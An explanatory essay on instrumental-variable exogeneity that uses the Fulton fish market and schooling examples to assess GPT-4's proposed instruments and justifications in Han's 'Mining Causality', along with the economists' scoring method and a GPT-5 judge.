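# Can a Language Model's Stated Reasons for Exogeneity Be Trusted?

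## What a reason for exogeneity has to show

In statistics and economics, a variable is exogenous when it is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome under study, and endogenous when it is related to them. Researchers need exogenous variables to estimate causal effects without an experiment, such as how much an extra year of school adds to earnings. They can't tell from the dataset alone whether a variable is exogenous, because the dataset doesn't include the unobserved causes, so they argue for exogeneity in prose.

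Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write this kind of prose easily. In *Mining Causality*, Han (2024) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to propose suitable variables for six well-known problems in economics. The model listed candidates with a short justification for each, typically in under a minute. Deciding whether to trust such justifications takes a little econometrics, because we need to know what a good one would have to show.

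### Why prices and quantities do not reveal demand

The usual teaching example is a fish market. *The Fulton Fish Market* (Graddy, 2006) uses 111 days of one New York dealer's records from 1991 and 1992, covering the price and quantity of whiting. According to *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014), the dealer sold 8,058 pounds at an average of 65 cents a pound on the first day and 2,224 pounds at a dollar a pound on the next.

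Suppose the government wants to know how much a tax on whiting would cut sales. A line fitted through points like these shows how buyers respond to a higher price if the price rose on the second day because the boats landed less fish, but not if demand changed too. For example, a restaurant with a banquet to cater pushes up both the price and the quantity sold, and the dealer's records don't show which mornings that happened.

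In causal inference terms, price is the treatment (the variable whose effect we want to estimate) and quantity is the outcome. The banquet is a hidden demand shock. It is also a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so any comparison that ignores it is biased.

The size of the bias depends on how much demand shocks vary relative to supply shocks. Imbens derives the slope that an ordinary regression (the best-fitting straight line) of log quantity on log price recovers when the two kinds of shock are unrelated. It is a weighted average of the positive supply slope and the negative demand slope, and the weight on supply is the demand shocks' share of the total variance of the shocks. With a true demand slope of −1 and a supply slope of +1, the regression gives 0 if the two kinds of shock are equally variable, so buyers look indifferent to price. If demand shocks have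 a third of the variance of supply shocks, it gives −0.5. More days of data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

An obvious objection is that ordinary regression might be fine after all, because the fish on sale each morning were caught the night before, so today's price can't affect today's supply. This is a good example of a reason for exogeneity, but it overlooks dealers' inventory, as Graddy and Kennedy point out in *When are supply and demand determined recursively rather than simultaneously?* Whiting stays fresh enough to sell for up to four days, so a dealer who dislikes today's price can keep some back and reduce today's supply.

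### What an instrument has to do

The standard solution is to find something that moves the price for reasons unconnected with the buyers, which economists call an instrument. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) traces the idea to P. G. Wright, who in 1928 wanted to estimate supply and demand for flaxseed separately and looked for "curve shifters". One of these was yield per acre, which depends mostly on the weather. A bad harvest raises the price without changing how much flaxseed buyers want at any given price, so the drop in purchases that follows shows how buyers respond to price.

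At Fulton the shifter is storms at sea. High waves and strong winds make fish hard to catch, so less fish arrives and the price goes up. A valid instrument has to meet three conditions, which Han sets out formally.

- Relevance: the instrument really shifts the treatment. Storms must change the price of fish.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Hold the price fixed and a storm must leave the quantity that buyers want unchanged. In symbols, Y(d, z) = Y(d), where Y(d, z) is the quantity buyers would take at price d in weather z.
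- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. Storms must not happen to fall on days when buyers want unusually much or little fish for other reasons.

All three fit in one causal diagram. Arrows run from storms to price, from price to quantity, and from the hidden demand shock to both price and quantity. The diagram has no arrow directly from storms to quantity and no connection between storms and the hidden shock, and the method depends on both being absent.

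Exclusion and independence can fail separately. If storms keep buyers at home, exclusion fails, because storms then affect the quantity sold by a second route. If storms cluster in the weeks before Christmas, when households buy more fish anyway, independence fails, even if no storm keeps a buyer at home. Authors often conflate the two. The textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables*, for example, first puts both under one heading, "Exogeneity Condition (Exclusion Restriction)", and lists them as separate assumptions only later, when it allows the treatment's effect to differ from person to person. It therefore helps to check which condition a writer or a model means by "exogeneity".

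Imbens reports that on stormy days at Fulton, log price was 0.34 higher and log quantity 0.36 lower. With storms as the instrument, dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives a demand slope of about −1.08 (calculated from unrounded figures), compared with −0.54 from the ordinary regression. A 10 percent rise in price would therefore cut sales by roughly 11 percent, not the 5 percent implied by the ordinary regression. The standard error, a measure of sampling noise, is 0.46, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the smaller figure. *Labour by Design* (2022) explains that if buyers respond differently on different days, the estimate can still be read as a weighted average of their responses.

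### What a small flaw costs

Suppose the conditions don't quite hold. Write D for the treatment (log price), Y for the outcome (log quantity), Z for the instrument (storms) and u for all the hidden causes of the outcome. Let the true model be

Y = βD + u

where β is the effect that the researcher wants. The instrumental-variable estimate is Cov(Z,Y)/Cov(Z,D). Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two variables tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Substituting the model for Y splits the top of that fraction into β·Cov(Z,D) + Cov(Z,u). Divide through, and in large samples

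estimate → β + Cov(Z,u)/Cov(Z,D).

The second term is the bias. It is zero if storms are unrelated to the hidden causes of demand. Otherwise the estimate is off, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true price effect is −1.0 and that storms raise prices, with a covariance of 0.20. Storms also keep a few buyers home, which gives them a covariance of −0.04 with the hidden causes of demand. The bias is −0.04/0.20 = −0.2, so the estimate is −1.2. If the covariance between storms and price fell to 0.05, perhaps because most of the fish now arrives frozen from elsewhere, the same −0.04 covariance would produce a bias of −0.04/0.05 = −0.8 and an estimate of −1.8.

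| Case | Cov(Z,D): storms and price | Cov(Z,u): storms and hidden demand | Estimate (truth: −1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instrument | 0.20 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Storms keep some buyers home | 0.20 | −0.04 | −1.2 |
| Same flaw, weaker link to price | 0.05 | −0.04 | −1.8 |

Bound, Jaeger and Baker, in *Problems with instrumental variables estimation*, popularized the warning that when an instrument explains little of the variation in the treatment, even a faint connection with the hidden causes can throw the estimate far off. So a reason for exogeneity can't be graded on plausibility alone. An argument that there is "probably almost no direct effect" may be good enough for a strong instrument but useless for a weak one.

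The same arithmetic applies to the real study, where a storm at Fulton raised log price by 0.34. If the storm also cut the day's demand by 5 percent by keeping customers away, the estimate would be too negative by about 0.05/0.34, or 0.15. That is well within the sampling noise, so an effect of that size wouldn't much change what we should conclude from those 111 days.

### Why the words carry the weight

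Relevance is testable because anyone with the recorded weather and prices can compute Cov(Z,D), but nobody can compute the other half of the bias term, Cov(Z,u), because u was not recorded. In the second row of the table, storms have a covariance of 0.20 with price and −0.24 with quantity. Those numbers fit equally well if the true effect is −1.0 and storms keep some buyers home, or if the true effect is −1.2 and storms don't keep buyers home. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowledge about fish buyers.

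Han calls exclusion restrictions "fundamentally untestable", except when a researcher has several instruments to compare, and describes the usual defence of them as rhetorical. Data can contradict some implications of a rationale, but they generally can't confirm that the instrument has no other route to the outcome. Mellon also observes in *Rain, rain, go away* that scholars mostly defend exclusion by arguing that it is plausible. A human economist defending an instrument is therefore in much the same position as a language model doing so, because both have to rely on verbal argument.

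Graddy's argument that weather affects only the supply of fish is a good example because it addresses specific ways the claim could be false. Bad weather on land might keep shoppers at home, so one set of estimates controls for rain and onshore weather, along with the day of the week, and the slope changes from −1.08 to −1.22. Storms might also lower the quality of the catch, which would put buyers off at any given price, but a footnote reports no apparent correlation between storms and quality. In each case, Graddy identifies a way storms could affect demand and gives some reason to think they don't, which is much more useful than a general assurance that the weather is outside anyone's control.

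It still isn't proof. The worry about buyers staying home is a natural one, and in Han's study a model told to find faults in the proposed instruments raised it against weather. The new estimate moving in the expected direction is also weak evidence. Hidden demand shocks pull the slope in the ordinary regression towards zero or beyond, so a valid instrument should give a steeper slope. When Hammarlund, Blomquist and Waldo used wind as the instrument in a study of Norwegian lobster, buyers' estimated responses to price were two to three times as large as in the ordinary regressions. But an instrument that keeps buyers at home also steepens the slope, so a steeper slope could be the result of that flaw rather than a sign that the instrument worked.

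Some rationales fail because of a fact that few people would think to check. Angrist and Krueger give the example of using weather in Brazil as an instrument for the price of coffee. The weather shifts supply and doesn't directly affect how much coffee American consumers want. However, professional buyers at the New York exchange may follow Brazilian weather reports and adjust their stocks in anticipation, in which case the weather shifts demand too. Mellon searches for such problems systematically. Different studies have used weather as an instrument for many different treatments, and each of those treatments is a possible extra route from weather to the outcome in another study. Mellon reports 194 potential violations in the article's subtitle. Not all of them will matter in a study of a fish market, but anyone defending a weather instrument now has a long list of specific alternative routes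 to address.

### Neighbouring claims

Researchers also ask models about exogeneity in other forms. Each form involves a claim that some connection between variables is absent, often one that runs through unmeasured causes. Some of these claims rule out more than others, so the answers aren't interchangeable.

The claim that the weekday is not a confounder is true if the weekday has no effect on price or no effect on quantity. At Fulton, the weekday clearly affects quantity, because Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays were the busy days. If it also affects price, it is a confounder, but a researcher can control for it by comparing Mondays with other Mondays.

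Exogeneity requires that price be unrelated to the hidden demand shock. "Price is unaffected by the demand shock" rules out only an effect of the shock on price, and the two can be related in other ways. Suppose a regulator posts fish prices a month ahead. A rush of buyers today can't change today's price. But if the regulator sees the holidays coming and posts higher prices for them, price and demand still rise together, so an ordinary regression isn't safe.

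The claim that storms are a valid instrument rules out more than either of these, and it also requires that storms shift the price. Storms must affect sales only through the price, and the two must have no common cause. A coin that the dealer tosses each morning and then ignores is exogenous and confounds nothing, but it is useless as an instrument because it doesn't affect the price. The price itself can be endogenous, which is the reason for using an instrument. So if a model correctly answers "no" when asked whether demand for fish affects the weather, its answer shows very little about whether the weather is a valid instrument for the price of fish.

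### Three ways for an answer to go wrong

When a model declares a variable exogenous and explains why, there are three things to check: whether the verdict is correct, whether the rationale (the text that gives the reasons) is sound, and whether the rationale is faithful. A rationale is sound if its premises are true and support the verdict. It is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to the verdict. Each of the three can fail while the other two hold, as three made-up answers show. In each answer, the model's verdict is that storms are a valid instrument for the price of fish.

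A verdict of exogeneity can be wrong even when the reasons for it are good. For example, a model might judge storms at sea to be a valid instrument in a fish market because the buyers order by telephone the evening before, from towns too far inland to notice a storm. These facts are in the description it was given, they are true, and they are what led it to its verdict. But unknown to everyone, one large customer caters for ferries that stay in port when the waves are high, and it orders less fish on those days, so the verdict is false. "Support" therefore has to mean good grounds, not proof, because validity requires that storms affect sales through no other route, and no list of premises can cover every possible route.

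Now suppose there are no ferries, so storms don't affect buyers directly, and the model writes that storms are a valid instrument because fish prices cannot change the weather. Suppose also that this is how it reached its verdict. The verdict is correct and the model has reported its reasoning accurately, but the rationale is unsound. Its premise is true but has no bearing on whether storms change what people buy. The same rationale could be given for a quayside market where half the customers stay home in the rain, and there storms would not be a valid instrument.

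In the last case, the market is again the one without a ferry, and the model gives the argument about telephone orders and inland towns. Its verdict is correct and its rationale is sound. But the model reached that verdict because storms and fish prices appear together in many econometrics texts, and it would have given the same answer about the quayside market. A researcher can still check the argument and use it, because its soundness doesn't depend on how the model produced it. The researcher would be wrong, though, to assume that the model weighed the facts about the buyers and would change its verdict if those facts changed.

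## Reading the reasons: what GPT-4 said about its proposed instruments

In *Mining Causality*, Han prints each instrument GPT-4 proposed next to the reason it gave, so anyone can check the reasons against the three conditions. The tables cover six settings. Two concern earnings, with college attendance as the treatment in one and years of schooling in the other. A third is the demand for fish, and a fourth is how a factory's output depends on labour and capital. The last two are about peer effects: how far farmers in an Indian village influence their neighbours' use of new methods, and how far Indonesian teenagers influence each other's smoking. The answers in each setting are unedited and come from the first run. Han revised the paper in October 2026, but the tables still hold GPT-4's answers, so they show what a 2023 model could do.

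### How Han got the answers

Han had GPT-4 play the person who chooses the treatment, because endogeneity usually comes from somebody's choice, and did not tell it that the goal was to find instruments. In the college setting, GPT-4 played a high school graduate deciding whether to attend. It first had to list forty measurable factors that could sway the decision but would affect later earnings only through college. These conditions restate relevance and exclusion in everyday language.

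For the second step, Han specified the character as a Catholic Asian student from California with a family income of $10,000 a year and college-educated parents. To apply the independence condition, Han had GPT-4 pick all of the forty factors that were "not associated with your innate ability and personality and school quality" and explain each choice.

The role-play also makes GPT-4 less likely to repeat known instruments. When Han asked for instrumental variables by name, GPT-4 mostly returned established ones and cited well-known papers as its sources. Han also found that asking for "purely random" factors often failed to ensure independence.

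The wording of the second step differs between settings. In the factory and fish settings, Han asked only for factors "not influenced by" the hidden shock, which is a weaker condition than "not associated with". A variable can be associated with a shock that doesn't influence it, as with the regulator who posts fish prices a month ahead. So a bad instrument in those settings may be a correct answer to the question GPT-4 was given.

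The second step cut the forty factors to 17 for college (in the 2024 version) and 16 for the factory. Han later had economists score the variables, but not the reasons, so the sorting and assessments of the reasons below are not Han's.

### Half an argument

Of the 17 reasons in the 2024 college table, 13 explain only why a factor would matter to someone choosing a college. For campus crime rates, GPT-4 wrote: "A safety factor that can determine the desirability of attending." For distance from home, a popular instrument in the literature, it mentioned family support and living costs. These reasons support relevance, the one condition that data could test. Only one of the 17 reasons, on religious affiliation, denies a link with earnings, and it doesn't explain why. None mentions innate ability or personality, although Han had named both in the prompt.

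The remaining three describe effects on earnings other than through college attendance, which Han had asked GPT-4 to rule out. GPT-4 wrote that career interests "can affect earnings through the relevance and quality of education received", that living near a city brings "subsequent career opportunities through internships and networking", and that a college's graduation rate "can influence future earnings by affecting the probability of graduation". If two students both go to college and one earns more because of a city internship, the city has affected earnings without changing who attends, and exclusion fails. By its own reasoning, GPT-4 should have removed these factors from the list.

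Brevity explains some of this. Han points out that GPT-4 will elaborate if the user asks, and a person who had to justify 17 factors in under a minute would skip steps too. But brevity doesn't explain the three reasons that contradict the verdict, because the contradiction is in what GPT-4 did write.

GPT-4's reasons show a similar gap where Han asked for control variables instead of instruments. The example was a study of how a minimum wage affects fast-food workers, which compared changes over time in places that raised the minimum wage with changes in places that didn't. A useful control here has to affect how wages would have changed without the increase. GPT-4 wrote that high staff turnover might indicate "wage dissatisfaction, pointing to the need for a minimum wage". That explains why a government might raise the minimum wage, but not whether turnover changes what restaurants pay.

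### Outside the student's control

GPT-4 proposed campus crime and the number of books in the college library as instruments for college. Applicants don't control either, but their ability can still be related to library size because it helps determine which college they attend. Colleges with large libraries tend to be rich and selective, so they admit able students. Library size is also close to being a measure of school quality, one of the hidden causes that Han had told GPT-4 to avoid.

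People who never went to college have no campus, so a researcher would also have to assign them one, probably the nearest. Independence would then require families near safe or well-stocked colleges to be no different from other families. That is doubtful, if only because homes in safe districts usually cost more.

In the factory setting, GPT-4 explicitly defended patents and intellectual property rights as "not directly influenced by a firm's internal productivity shocks". This is true of patent law, which a single factory can't change. But patent law is the same for every factory in a country, so it can't explain why one of them hires more than another. Firms do differ in the patents they own, but a firm that is good at inventing things may well be good at making them too.

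### Parents' education and other things that come first

A child's parents usually finish their own education long before the child chooses a college, so the child's choice can't affect it. That rules out reverse causation but not a common cause or a second route to the outcome, and both are easy to find with parents' education. Educated parents may pass on abilities, help with homework and know people who are hiring.

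GPT-4's stated reason was that college-educated parents' influence on the decision "may be more motivational rather than financial". This doesn't support exogeneity, because a parent who motivates a child to apply to college has probably been motivating the child in other ways for years, and the results raise the child's wages.

Carneiro and Heckman (2002), in *The Evidence on Credit Constraints in Post-Secondary Schooling*, checked several such instruments against data. Their sample was white men in a long-running American survey whose participants took the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which gives a rough measure of the ability that most datasets lack. Write S for schooling, A for ability and γ for the effect of ability on log wages. If ability is the only hidden cause that matters, then in large samples

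bias of the instrumental-variable estimate = γ · Cov(Z,A)/Cov(Z,S)

bias of the ordinary regression = γ · Cov(S,A)/Var(S).

The first line is the bias formula from the fish market, with ability as the hidden cause. Dividing it by the second line gives the correlation of Z with A, divided by the product of the correlations of Z with S and of S with A. Carneiro and Heckman report all three correlations, and the last column below gives the ratio for their figures. A ratio above 1 means that the instrument makes the bias worse.

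| Proposed instrument | Correlation with schooling | Correlation with test score | Bias relative to ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's education | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Father's education | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| Local unemployment rate | −0.07 | −0.04 | 1.5 |
| Distance to college | −0.05 | −0.05 | 2.7 |

The figures for parents' education are precise, and they imply that a researcher who used it as an instrument to remove ability bias would end up with about 70 percent more of that bias. The figure for distance is much less precise, because both correlations are only about two standard errors from zero. These are also raw correlations. Holding family background fixed, as Han's prompt asked GPT-4 to do, might remove much of the link between distance and ability.

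In that same prompt, the character was Catholic and the character's parents had been to college, so neither fact could vary within the scenario. GPT-4 nevertheless listed parents' education and religious affiliation as instruments. Once a researcher compares only students whose parents have the same education, parents' education can't shift anyone's decision, so it fails the relevance condition too.

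### A second route to the outcome

GPT-4 also proposed the local unemployment rate as an instrument for schooling, on the grounds that young people stay in education when jobs are scarce. But if the local economy is still depressed when they look for work a few years later, they earn less however long they stayed in school, so unemployment also affects earnings other than through schooling.

The data don't clearly support the relevance half of the argument either. In the survey that Carneiro and Heckman used, young men from counties with higher unemployment had slightly less schooling. GPT-4's mechanism could still be right, because a temporary downturn might keep some teenagers in school even in a county that has had weak schools and few jobs for decades. But a researcher would have to separate the effect of the downturn from that of long-term poverty, and the unemployment rate in a single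 year reflects both.

In the fish setting, GPT-4 proposed general economic conditions as an instrument for the price. This is a poor instrument because economic conditions affect demand directly. In a recession, fewer people eat out, so restaurants order less fish at any given price. The answer does meet the request for something "not influenced by" the demand shock, since a rush of buyers at one market doesn't cause a recession. Storms are a better instrument because they happen at sea, away from the customers.

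In the smoking setting, GPT-4 gave a reason that supports independence but undermines exclusion. It defended local rules on tobacco advertising as an instrument by observing that they "affect all residents uniformly", regardless of who their friends are. This is a better argument for independence than most, since teenagers presumably don't choose their friends based on advertising rules. But the rules also apply to the teenager whose smoking is the outcome, and fewer cigarette advertisements may directly discourage that teenager from smoking, whatever the friends do. The instrument could work if the friends live under different rules, which is possible on social media, and if the researcher also accounts for the rules where the teenager lives.

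Carneiro and Heckman raise a further problem for popular college instruments, including some that GPT-4 listed, such as distance. Students who are short of money may attend a cheaper and worse college instead of skipping college. A long distance or a high price can then lower earnings by changing which college people attend, even if it is unrelated to their ability. GPT-4 described savings as affecting which colleges a student can choose without taking on too much debt, but it did not present this as an objection.

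### Differing from person to person

With the farmers, GPT-4 relied on another argument, that a factor differs even among similar people. People befriend others like themselves, so two friends may both plant a new seed because both enjoy trying things, and it will look as though one persuaded the other. Han therefore asked for factors not influenced by whatever had brought the farmers together.

GPT-4 answered that the number of training sessions a farmer attends "may vary widely among farmers with similar backgrounds", and that access to credit "isn't necessarily shared among all peers". Most of the ten reasons in this table have the same form. But values that vary from person to person can still be related. Brothers differ in height, for example, yet their heights are related to their parents'. If keen farmers attend more training and also have keen friends, a friend's training record predicts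 a farmer's own keenness, even if no two people in the village attended the same number of sessions.

One instrument GPT-4 proposed in the smoking setting was academic performance. It acknowledged that grades might be correlated with family background but still concluded that they were "somewhat independent" of how friends come together. Whether that is independent enough depends on how strongly a teenager's grades change that teenager's influence on friends, which GPT-4 didn't discuss. A weak effect would magnify the remaining bias.

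GPT-4 also missed an instrument that economists have used for farmers, the size of a farmer's landholding. Its validity depends on local history. Land size might be unrelated to what farmers and their friends have in common if families hold the plots that their grandparents received for reasons unconnected with skill, but it won't be if the best farmers have been buying out their neighbours. General knowledge about farming can't settle which is true of a particular district, and Han's prompt described the place only as a village in rural India.

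### The factory and its hidden shock

The factory setting needs more explanation because the hidden shock is productivity, which is easy to confuse with output. A standard model is

y = β₀ + βₖk + βₗl + ω + ε

where y, k and l are the logarithms of output, capital and labour. The researcher wants βₖ and βₗ, which measure how much more the factory makes with more capital or more staff. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, divide the hidden causes of output according to what the firm knows. It can't foresee ε. It does know or can predict ω, which covers such things as the manager's ability, expected machine breakdowns and the expected rate of defects.

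An ordinary regression is biased because of ω. A manager who expects the machines to run well this year hires more people. Output then rises partly because of the new staff and partly because the machines ran well, and the regression attributes some of the machines' contribution to the staff.

Input prices are an obvious candidate for an instrument. When wages go up, the firm hires fewer people, but a pay rise doesn't repair a machine. Economists have long argued about them, though. Ackerberg and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Griliches and Mairesse, note that price differences between firms may reflect differences in quality. A firm that pays more per hour may have hired better workers, who produce more. Prices may also differ because firms buy different amounts. If a supplier gives discounts on large orders, productive firms buy more and pay less per unit, so the price depends on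 ω.

GPT-4 listed input prices in the first step and dropped them in the second, and Han reports that it did so over multiple runs. GPT-4 was asked for factors that productivity shocks do not influence, so dropping labour costs implies that productivity shocks do influence them. This is a good reason, because a firm having an unusually productive year may raise pay to attract new staff or to share the gains with existing staff. Han notes that the omission agrees with economists' own doubts.

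GPT-4 did not apply the same reasoning to the instruments it kept. It kept real estate prices, even though productive firms can also afford expensive premises. It also kept the company's financial health, which several productive years would improve and which fails even the weaker test in the prompt.

Han had asked GPT-4 whether productivity influences each factor, but 13 of its 16 written reasons addressed the reverse, whether the factor influences productivity. For example, it wrote that interest rates affect borrowing "without altering current productivity levels", and that financial health shapes how a firm pays for its inputs "rather than directly influencing their productivity". Those statements bear on exclusion, which the 2024 prompt also asked about, but not on whether a productive firm becomes a financially healthy one. Only the reasons for patents, legal compliance and social responsibility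 programmes addressed what influences the factor itself.

Some of the 13 don't establish exclusion either. GPT-4 wrote that regulatory changes "can necessitate changes in production processes", but then wrote that they don't directly affect the productivity of inputs "once deployed". A rule that makes a factory change its process may well change how much the same workers and machines can produce.

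The mistake is easiest to miss with the candidate "strategic objectives", because a ten-year plan seems unrelated to this year's defect rate. GPT-4 argued that long-term objectives may dictate what kinds of inputs a firm buys "without affecting current input productivity". But ω includes the manager's ability, and the manager probably helped write the plan, so the objectives may be correlated with ω.

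Productivity also persists. In the models that Ackerberg and colleagues discuss, a firm that is productive today expects to be productive tomorrow, so it invests more. If a firm kept, for example, 90 percent of its productivity lead each year, it would still have 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the lead after five years. A plan drawn up five years ago, when the firm was doing well, would then be related to its productivity now. Han's milder reservation about these candidates is that long-term decisions affect long-term output, which may or may not be the output under study.

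### The better reasons

Some of GPT-4's candidates are good, and exchange rates are the best in the factory setting. GPT-4 explained that they change the price of imported inputs "without directly impacting the productivity of existing inputs", which covers relevance and most of exclusion. It didn't argue independence, but that argument is easy to supply, because one plastics factory doesn't affect the exchange rate. *Estimating Production Functions in Differentiated Product Industries with Quantity Information* (de Roux, Eslava and colleagues) uses real exchange rates in this way for Colombian makers of rubber and plastic products.

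A researcher would still need facts that GPT-4 didn't mention. All firms in a country face the same exchange rates, so comparing firms requires that they buy their materials from different countries and didn't choose their suppliers in anticipation of currency movements. If a firm also exports to the country it buys from, a stronger foreign currency raises its sales revenue along with its costs. Revenue would then be a bad measure of output, and the researcher would want physical quantities, which de Roux and colleagues have. The firm might also switch to cheaper and worse materials, which would be a second way for exchange rates to affect output.

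Fuel costs, one of the proposed instruments for the fish market, affect the supply of fish, as storms do. Boats burn diesel, and a restaurant ordering whiting has no reason to care what the diesel cost. But fuel is also used to transport other food, so higher fuel prices may raise the price of chicken and lead some buyers to switch to fish. Fuel prices may also rise in a boom, when more people eat out. And Graddy's records cover only 111 days, in which fuel prices might not move enough to change the price of fish much.

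Compulsory schooling laws, which GPT-4 proposed as an instrument for years of education, are probably the strongest of the familiar candidates. A legislature sets the age at which children may leave school, so a teenager's ability doesn't influence it. Unlike the size of a library, it also doesn't depend on where an able student chooses to go. The law clearly affects a known group, the students who would otherwise have left earlier.

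"The legislature decided" is only the start of a sound rationale, because a state that made children stay in school longer may have been hiring better teachers at the same time. In the United States, the South adopted compulsory schooling laws later than other regions, and its schools and wages were also changing in different ways. The researcher needs to know what else changed when the law did, and ideally to compare places that were developing alike.

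Small differences between states matter here because the laws moved schooling so little. Early American laws requiring seven or eight years of school added about a tenth of a year on average. Suppose wages were 1 percent higher in states with such a law for unrelated reasons. The estimated return to a year of schooling would then be too high by 0.01/0.1, or about 10 percentage points, so a true return of 7 percent would be estimated as about 17 percent.

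Researchers have also used season of birth as an instrument for schooling, because children born early in the year start school older and compulsory schooling laws let them leave having completed less of it. In the data that Carneiro and Heckman used, being born between January and March had almost no correlation with the ability score, as independence requires. But its correlation with schooling was only 0.016, with a standard error of about the same size, so the instrument would be nearly useless in a sample like theirs.

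### Chicken wings and the Texas ice storm

GPT-4's mistakes in these tables might come partly from having to answer in one sentence. A conversation from October 2023 would be a poor test of current models, but it shows what GPT-4 said when it could explain its answers at length.

In *Dialogue with Cosmos*, Cunningham (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 material from the instrumental variables chapter of his textbook and had it play an adviser called Cosmos. He played Miles, an employee of the pizza chain Papa Johns who wants to know how the price of chicken wings affects sales.

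Miles explained that the company sets the price of wings at the commodity price of chicken plus a constant. Cosmos replied that the commodity price "seems to fulfill the conditions for a valid instrument", since it was unlikely to directly affect demand for wings. Miles then asked whether commodity prices also depend on supply and demand. Cosmos called this an excellent point but kept the instrument, suggesting that outside factors probably influence the commodity price more than demand at Papa Johns does.

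This is the library mistake again. The national price of chicken can be related to a pizza chain's demand even if the chain is too small to move that price. When a big football game makes the whole country want wings, both the commodity price and orders at Papa Johns go up.

Miles, rather than Cosmos, proposed the better instrument, a Texas ice storm in early 2021 that killed chickens and raised prices nationwide. Cosmos endorsed it at once, and mentioned that a storm might disrupt people's routines or incomes only after Miles asked what could make it a bad instrument. In response to a further question, Cosmos gave a useful list of seven things to check, including the availability of substitutes and what competitors did.

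Miles answered that the storm hit only Texas, while Papa Johns sells in over 300 markets, so it could hardly change tastes in Kentucky or California. Cosmos agreed, but wrongly extended the point to substitutes. The storm raised the price of chicken for every restaurant in the country. If a rival in Kentucky also raised its prices, some of its customers may have switched to Papa Johns, and the storm would have shifted demand there without reaching the state. Because prices rose everywhere at once, there was also no unaffected market for comparison, so any other national change in those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the price.

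## How economists rate the variables that models defend

A variable can be a good instrument even if GPT-4 gave a poor reason for it, so Han also asked economists about the variables. Nine empirical economists saw all 70 candidates from the six settings, along with GPT-4's reasons, and scored each variable from 1 to 5 for validity and for familiarity (Han's term is "non-novelty"). A familiarity score of 5 means the economist thought researchers had very probably used the variable as an instrument before.

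The experts gave only middling validity scores even to the instruments they recognised. For each setting, Han averaged the scores from experts who rated an instrument 5 for familiarity, and used that average as a benchmark for the newer candidates.

| Setting | Candidates | Benchmark validity | Novel candidates at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| College attendance | 14 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Years of schooling | 7 | 3.19 | 2 |
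| Demand for fish | 12 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Factory output | 16 | 3.72 | 1 |
| Farmers | 10 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Teenage smoking | 11 | 2.00 | 10 |

(The college list is shorter than the one from 2024, which had 17 entries.)

Han concludes that GPT-4 can find instruments that experts consider novel and at least as valid as established ones. By this count, 21 candidates fit that description, but the standard is low. All 70 candidates came from GPT-4, so the new ones are compared with the familiar instruments it happened to list, not the best ones economists have. In the college list, the candidates that Han traces to earlier papers are distance, siblings in college and parents' education. Using parents' education as the instrument would have made ability bias about 70 percent worse in Carneiro and Heckman's data.

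The bar is lowest for teenage smoking, where ten of the eleven candidates cleared it, including academic performance with an average of exactly 2.00. In the same setting, scores given with a familiarity rating of 4 averaged 3.00. If that average had been the bar, only four of the ten would have passed: friends' access to smartphones, two measures of how widely a teenager's posts spread, and local rules on tobacco advertising.

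### How few scores an average can hold

To decide whether a candidate was "novel and at least as valid", Han used validity scores only from the experts who considered it novel. Han grouped these experts by whether they gave the candidate a 1 or a 2 for familiarity, and counted the candidate if either group's average validity score reached the benchmark. Fuel costs, for example, averaged 4.00 in one such group, one point above the fish-market benchmark.

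With nine experts spread over five levels of familiarity, some of these groups must be very small. Of the 21 averages that passed, 12 are whole numbers, including those for fuel costs, exchange rates and farmers' access to credit. This suggests very small groups, because a single expert's score is always a whole number, while the average of three scores is whole only about a third of the time. Other groups were bigger. The average of 2.40 for the number of social media platforms a teenager uses, for example, requires five experts.

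A candidate that most economists would rate poorly can pass by chance when few of them score it. Suppose 30 percent of economists would give a candidate a 1 for validity, 35 percent a 2, 20 percent a 3, 10 percent a 4 and 5 percent a 5. Its true average is 2.25, well below the fish-market benchmark of 3.00. If one randomly chosen expert scores it alone, it still passes 35 percent of the time. With two experts the chance is 26 percent, and with all nine it is about 4 percent. If the candidate gets one score in each of the two novelty groups, it has two chances to pass, and the probability that it passes at least once is 58 percent.

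Eleven fish-market candidates were eligible, since Han excluded weather as an established instrument. Eleven mediocre candidates with one score each would produce about four passes, which is the number Han found. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 found anything better than mediocre. The four didn't necessarily pass by chance, though, and there are good arguments for fuel costs in particular.

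The method also discards the opinions of the experts who recognised the variable, even though they may know the most about it. Exchange rates are the only "novel" success in the factory setting, but de Roux and colleagues used them for Colombian manufacturers. Averaging all nine validity scores for each candidate would have avoided both problems.

### GPT-5 as a stand-in for the economists

Han also wanted to find the best way of prompting, which meant scoring 6,000 more candidates. That was too many for nine economists, so Han built an LLM judge, a language model that predicts the scores economists would give.

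The first step was to reduce the noise in the survey. Some experts are more lenient than others, and good instruments are harder to find in some settings. Han therefore fitted a model in which

P(expert j gives candidate i a score of s or less) = Λ(κₛ − θᵢ − bⱼ).

Here θᵢ is the candidate's underlying quality, bⱼ is the expert's leniency, and κₛ is the cutoff between a score of s and the next one up. Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A better candidate or a more lenient expert makes a low score less likely. The model also moves each candidate's estimated quality towards the average for its setting, and moves it further when the scores are few or erratic. The result estimates the score a typical expert would give. At this stage, Han could include two more experts, whose validity scores were incomplete.

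Next, Han gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the definition of a valid instrument, a description of the setting, and the smoothed scores of all but one of the surveyed candidates in that setting. GPT-5 then scored the remaining candidate. Han repeated this for all 70 candidates, so GPT-5 never saw the experts' rating of the candidate it was scoring.

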